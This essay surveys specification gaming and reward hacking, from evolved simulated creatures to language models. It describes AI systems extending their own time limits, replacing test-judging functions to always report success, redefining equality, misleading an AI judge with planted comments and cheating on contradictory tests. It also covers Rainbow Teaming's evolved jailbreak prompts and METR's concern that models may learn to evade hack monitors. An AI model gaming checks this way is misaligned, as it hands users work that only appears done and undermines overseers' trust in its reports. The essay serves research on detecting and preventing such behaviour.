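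The AI Scientist, which Sakana AI built with two universities in 2024, faced the same kind of limit as GenProg's sleeping programs. It uses language models to propose machine learning experiments, write and run the code, and write up the results. Its designers gave each experiment two hours. When one took too long, the system edited the code to extend the limit to four hours instead of making the experiment faster. In another run, it added a command that made the script relaunch itself repeatedly until it crashed. The designers say they could easily spot and patch such attempts. The time limit failed because it was in code the system was allowed to edit, so an obvious repair would be to enforce the limit from outside that code.

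Some newer systems also use a model as the judge. ACES, a 2024 system for building a varied collection of programming puzzles, used one language model to write each puzzle to match a chosen set of skills, such as dynamic programming, and another to read the code and label the skills it required. In a trial that began with three puzzles, the first model put a comment at the top of its code that listed the requested skills as necessary. The second model labeled the puzzle with those skills even when the code was simple and unrelated to them, so the collection appeared to fill with sophisticated puzzles. The team solved this by showing the judge only the solution's code, without the comments.

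Dharna and colleagues call the comments lies, which may be too strong. The instructions had already named the skills, so a model that only repeated its instructions in a comment would have produced the same result. As with the deleted files, the outcome alone is not enough to tell whether anything was trying to deceive the judge.

Rainbow Teaming, also from 2024, used evolution to search for prompts that would make a language model give unsafe answers, so that its developers could fix the weaknesses. A prompt's fitness was the probability, according to a separate classifier, that the model's answer was unsafe. Some of the evolved prompts were so strange that the classifier marked safe answers as unsafe, and the collection filled up with prompts that did not work. The fault resembles the one in *Doom*, where a network made bad predictions in situations unlike its training data, and the search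 kept finding those situations. The researchers replaced the classifier with a judge that compares answers with each other. Mikayel Samvelyan, who worked on the project, says that this proved "more resilient", which does not necessarily mean that it closed the loophole.

A flaw in a checker can also go unnoticed for years because no program has explored enough to expose it. In the dungeon game *NetHack*, one benchmark task is to reach a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down. Martin Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent by reinforcement learning, with extra rewards based on a language model's assessment of progress in the game, and it succeeded 40 per cent of the time. They found that the agent had stayed on the first level, where it killed and ate a yellow mould that causes hallucinations. A hallucinating player sees each monster change into another at every step,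 and eventually one next to the agent looked like the Oracle. The task's reward code checked only what was displayed, so it recorded a success. Earlier algorithms had used the same code without finding this flaw, and Klissarov and colleagues suspect that theirs found it because it explored the game more thoroughly.

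## Krakovna's list and the arguments built on it, 2018 to 2026

Krakovna's list owes little to Shane. When Krakovna announced it, eleven days before Shane's post, she thanked Gwern Branwen, a writer with a collection of similar cases, the AI researcher Catherine Olsson, and Alex Irpan. Some entries later credited Shane. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a third party's copy of the spreadsheet, has 62 entries, the newest from 2021. Fourteen trace to the Lehman paper and ten credit Branwen. Four credit "Lehman et al, 2018 / Janelle Shane" and link to the paper but not the post. The four are the falling towers, the somersaulting poles, the clapping jumpers and the soft robots that sank into the floor.

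Shane's other seven examples appear in the list without her name. The *Doom* example is credited to David Ha, who ran the experiment. The entries that do name her use different wording. Shane wrote that robots "learned to manipulate time", while the list more clearly describes creatures passing through the floor between time steps. The list also introduces an error by describing the distant tic-tac-toe moves as invalid, though they were legal.

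In a later review, Krakovna wrote that the list had started with 30 examples and that people had sent in 20 more through a form. The work had taken Krakovna about ten hours, because others had already found and summarised most of the cases. By April 2020, Krakovna and colleagues counted around 60 examples. A later copy, which somebody posted under the title *Goal Misgeneralisation*, has 69 entries but no column for credits, so it no longer names Shane. Seven of the 69 concern language models, up from one in the earlier copy. The newest entries date from 2023, though the live spreadsheet may have grown since. In July 2026, forum posts were still linking to Krakovna's announcement.

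### Which surprises count

Krakovna limited the list to behaviour that is clearly a hack, and left out results that were merely surprising or poor. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate a hack with a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it turned the block upside down. They contrast this with move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts found the move baffling, and it helped win the game. Both were unexpected ways to score well, but they differ in whether the people involved wanted the result. Krakovna and colleagues concede that they have no objective way to tell the two kinds apart.

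Shane's opening example, the image recogniser that labelled empty green fields as sheep, fails this test for another reason. Most sheep in its training photographs presumably stood on grass, so detecting grass gave the right answers there. In an empty field it gave a wrong answer, which would not raise the recogniser's score under any sensible scoring method.

The example is closer to goal misgeneralisation. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) use this term in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* for a system that remains competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal there, although its reward was correct. The fit is loose because an image recogniser hardly has goals. Krakovna and colleagues also count the choice of training environment as part of the specification. Under that broad definition, a set of photographs with sheep only on grass would be a badly specified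 task.

Some of the newer language model entries do not clearly meet the original test. In one, Microsoft's Bing chatbot insisted to a user that 16 December 2022 was still in the future, and in another, Meta's Galactica model made up scientific papers. Both look more like errors than hacks, since nobody has identified a score that they raised. A summarising model fits the test better. It was trained only on ROUGE, which measures how many words a summary shares with a human one, and it produced gibberish that scored well.

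### Gaming a reward and tampering with it

Krakovna also used the examples to distinguish two kinds of fault. In reward gaming, the designer has defined the reward badly. In reward tampering, the definition may be sound, but its implementation is faulty or the program can interfere with it.

Krakovna's example of reward gaming is the boat-racing video game *CoastRunners*, in which players are supposed to finish a course but earn points by hitting targets along it. Dharna and colleagues retell how Dario Amodei and Jack Clark trained a program to maximise the score in 2016. The program found a lagoon where its boat could circle forever, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished, yet on average the program scored 20 per cent more than human players. The game counted the points as intended, and the mistake was using them to measure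 racing. Krakovna's example of tampering is the *Q\*bert* player that scored nearly a million points through a bug in the game.

The 2020 article by Krakovna and colleagues uses "tampering" more narrowly, to mean changing the stored form of the objective, whether that is a reward function on a computer or a preference in somebody's head. They imagine a traffic system that earns high ratings by nudging people towards destinations that are easy to reach. They put simulator bugs in a separate category. *Q\*bert* no longer counts as tampering under this definition, because the player only hopped between platforms and never altered how the game kept score.

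In the earlier review, Krakovna had written that there were no real examples of a program gaining control of its reward channel. GenProg's deletion of the answer files, which was on the list, comes close. Clearer cases have appeared since. METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI systems can do, describes its tests of OpenAI's o3 model in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one programming task, o3 replaced the function that judged its answers with one that always reported success. In another, it redefined "equal" so that any answer matched the correct one.

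### One loophole or fifty

Krakovna's main argument is that closing loopholes one at a time does not scale. People who see a single example tend to reply that the designer could simply close that loophole, but Krakovna found that they can see the problem with this approach more easily when shown 50.

The number of entries alone doesn't prove that, because most come from separate projects, and 50 projects that each needed one small repair would produce a list just as long. Projects such as Krčah's jumpers or Ofria's digital organisms, where a repair led to another exploit, are better evidence. Dharna and colleagues add a case from the strategy game *StarCraft II*, where Mikayel Samvelyan's team rewarded programs for damaging enemy units. Some enemies had shields that recharged, so the programs let them recover and damaged them again. In experiments without that reward, the programs left the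 area in which they controlled their troops, and the game's own, fairly competent AI took over the fighting.

Some loopholes do have a general remedy, though. The list includes a bicycle simulation from 1998 whose learner earned a reward for getting closer to a goal but paid nothing for moving away. It learned to ride in circles. Suppose a loop passes 10 metres closer to the goal on one side than on the other. The rider earns 10 metres of progress on every lap and never has to arrive. Now give each position *s* a value Φ(*s*), such as minus its distance from the goal, and make the reward for each move

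*F* = Φ(new position) − Φ(old position).

These differences add up to zero over a closed loop, because each position's value is added once and subtracted once. (If later rewards count for less than earlier ones, the formula needs a small correction.) Krakovna and colleagues mention in passing that extra rewards can change which behaviour is best unless they have this form, which is called "potential-based". A designer who follows this rule closes a class of loopholes without having to imagine each one. The rule would not have helped with the *Doom* fireballs or the soft robots, where the fault was in the simulator.

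Krakovna and colleagues give another reason to doubt repairs. A slightly wrong specification may be harmless while the algorithm is weak and can find only ordinary solutions, but a stronger algorithm may find an intricate solution that nobody wanted. Tests on a current system therefore provide little evidence of how a stronger one will behave.

Competent designers can miss loopholes that seem obvious afterward. One reader of Krakovna's list thought the outcomes so obvious that it was hard to see why anybody needed convincing. Lehman and colleagues had warned against such hindsight, and Krakovna replied that 50 loopholes look much less obvious than one. METR's tests are stronger evidence because the designers were looking for loopholes in advance. They had tried their tasks on people and AI agents, partly to make the tasks robust to cheating, and o3 still found ways to cheat.

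### Measured rates in language models

Like the Lehman paper's anecdotes, the list is enough to show that specification gaming can happen, but it cannot show how common it is. A company deciding whether to trust a coding assistant needs to know how often it happens. Several teams have since measured this, and their results range from under 1 per cent to nearly 100 per cent.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests in two existing sets of programming tasks so that the tests contradicted the written instructions. They told each model to follow the instructions and not to modify the tests. A program that followed the instructions would fail, so every pass was a hack. On repairs to real software with one altered test, GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the time. When the team instead added a test that contradicted an existing one, it passed 54 per cent of the time.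 On short programming puzzles with one altered test, its pass rate was 2.9 per cent.

These figures apply only when honest success is impossible, so they do not measure how often GPT-5 cheated in ordinary work. In *EvilGenie* (2025), another set of programming tests, hacking was likewise much more common on the few problems whose tests were faulty or rejected valid answers.

The cheating rate also depended on the instructions. On the short puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92 per cent of the time with a loose prompt and 1 per cent with a strict one, which told it to stop and explain if a test was wrong. On repairs to real software, the strict prompt reduced the rate only from 66 to 54 per cent. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but also made the models worse at honest work. Making the tests read-only, a protection GenProg's answer files lacked, stopped models from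 editing them, but models could still write code that recognised a particular test and returned the expected answer.

Without trying to provoke hacking, METR found that o3 hacked in 0.7 per cent of runs on HCAST, a broad collection of tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, hacking was more than 43 times as common, or roughly 30 per cent, and on one task it happened in every run. METR suggests that the rate may have been higher on RE-Bench because models could read the whole scoring function, or because the tasks were harder. Both rates are probably underestimates, because when METR compared its two ways of finding suspicious runs on an older model, each caught cases that the other had missed.

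The most recent experiments suggest that the rate of specification gaming can vary even for one model on one kind of task. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty test, and its instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. Among agents running GPT-5.6 Luna, 7 per cent broke this rule when working alone. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 33 per cent broke it in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

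In the team experiment, 94 per cent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, against 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. Another experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record:

| Model | No cheats | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

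Rejected cheats still influenced other agents. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one in the record also cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

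Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. Within a single conversation, 70 per cent of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, against 32 per cent of those who started with an empty record. But the habit did not carry over when the networks moved on to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a record of accepted cheats changes behaviour, but weaker evidence about how often a first cheat occurs in real use.

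### What "cheating" implies

Both Shane and the list use verbs that suggest intent. One entry describes a robot hand that "pretends" to grasp an object in order to trick a human judge. The judge was choosing between video clips, and the hand had moved between the camera and the object, so it appeared to be grasping the object. Training only had to reinforce the movements that people preferred, so the robot needed no idea of a judge or a trick. Dharna and colleagues similarly note that programs that stayed on the early levels of *NetHack* to collect easy points did not know that anybody disapproved. The standard definition of specification gaming avoids the problem because it mentions only the objective and the outcome.

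METR argues that the boat-racing program could not have known it was hacking, because it knew nothing about races, whereas modern language models can describe what their designers want. After o3 planned one of its hacks, METR asked it ten times whether the plan matched what the user wanted, and it answered "no" every time, though on some other tasks it reliably answered "yes". In one task, telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference. It hacked in 14 of 20 runs even when the prompt presented the work as helping scientists with real research.

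o3's later answer shows that it could recognise the conflict, but not that it had considered it beforehand. METR also acknowledges that a model might treat a test as a puzzle where unusual solutions are welcome. "Cheating" is still a fairer word here than it was for Sims's towers, because the model had access to the rule it was breaking.

### From evolved creatures to trained models

Dharna and colleagues answer doubts about whether the stories on the list, even if true, are relevant to language models by arguing that different methods keep arriving at similar exploits. Reinforcement learning later produced a walker with very long legs that fell towards its goal, much like Sims's tall creatures, and a humanoid that moved along on its hips, much like the robot that walked on its elbows. Krakovna and colleagues similarly argue that simulator bugs are relevant outside simulations, because someone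 designing a system for real roads may also wrongly assume that the software routing the traffic has no flaws.

The comparison is imperfect, however, because Sims's creatures spread as a result of the score they exploited, while a language model receives no reward for hacking one of METR's tests. The model's habit must come from elsewhere, most plausibly from training on similar tasks.

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner tested this link in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026). They built eight settings, five of them unrelated to programming. In one, a model that was short of its sales quota could reach it by recording an invalid sale. They compared four models before and after reinforcement learning meant to improve reasoning. Each model gamed the tasks more often after the training, by between 32 and 170 per cent. The average increase was 301 per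 cent in the programming settings and 43 per cent in the others. This fits the idea that training causes the gaming, since much of the training involved code. Part of the increase may reflect skill, because before the training some of the models could not get far enough in the harder tasks to exploit them.

### Shane's cake and the risk from AI

Zhong and colleagues' results give some support to the closing joke on AI Weirdness, in which the program picks cake because it is easier than killing everyone. When models could stop and ask for human help, an easy, honest alternative to cheating, GPT-5's cheating rate on contradictory software tests fell from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12. The option reduced Claude Opus 4.1's cheating much less.

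But the programs in Shane's own examples were competing for the highest score, not choosing the easiest of several equally good solutions. Krčah's first rule usually produced small jumpers, and under his second, somersaulting poles still scored higher than ordinary jumps. Ease affects which solution a search finds first, but if the score has no upper limit, a strong enough search will abandon an easy solution for any that scores better.

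The joke also implies that a program would have to set out to kill. In the aircraft example, the controller would have killed the pilot without aiming to. Alignment researchers find this pattern more worrying because the harm is a by-product of getting a high score.

Shane's other statements are closer to this view than the joke suggests. In a 2019 TED talk, she said the danger of AI is that it will do exactly what we ask, not that it will rebel. Her book *You Look Like a Thing and I Love You*, published the same year, argues that AI is dangerous because it isn't smart enough, not because it is too smart. The book's argument fits GenProg and the sheep recogniser well but o3 less well, since o3 could identify that its plan went against the user's wishes.

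METR considered the hacks it had seen fairly harmless, because they were easy to spot and o3's output openly described them. Its main concern was that if developers penalise a model during training whenever a monitor detects a hack, the model may learn to hack in ways the monitor misses. METR therefore prefers to use the monitor to find faults in the scoring code and then repair them. Sims and Krčah also repaired faults when they found their creatures exploiting them.
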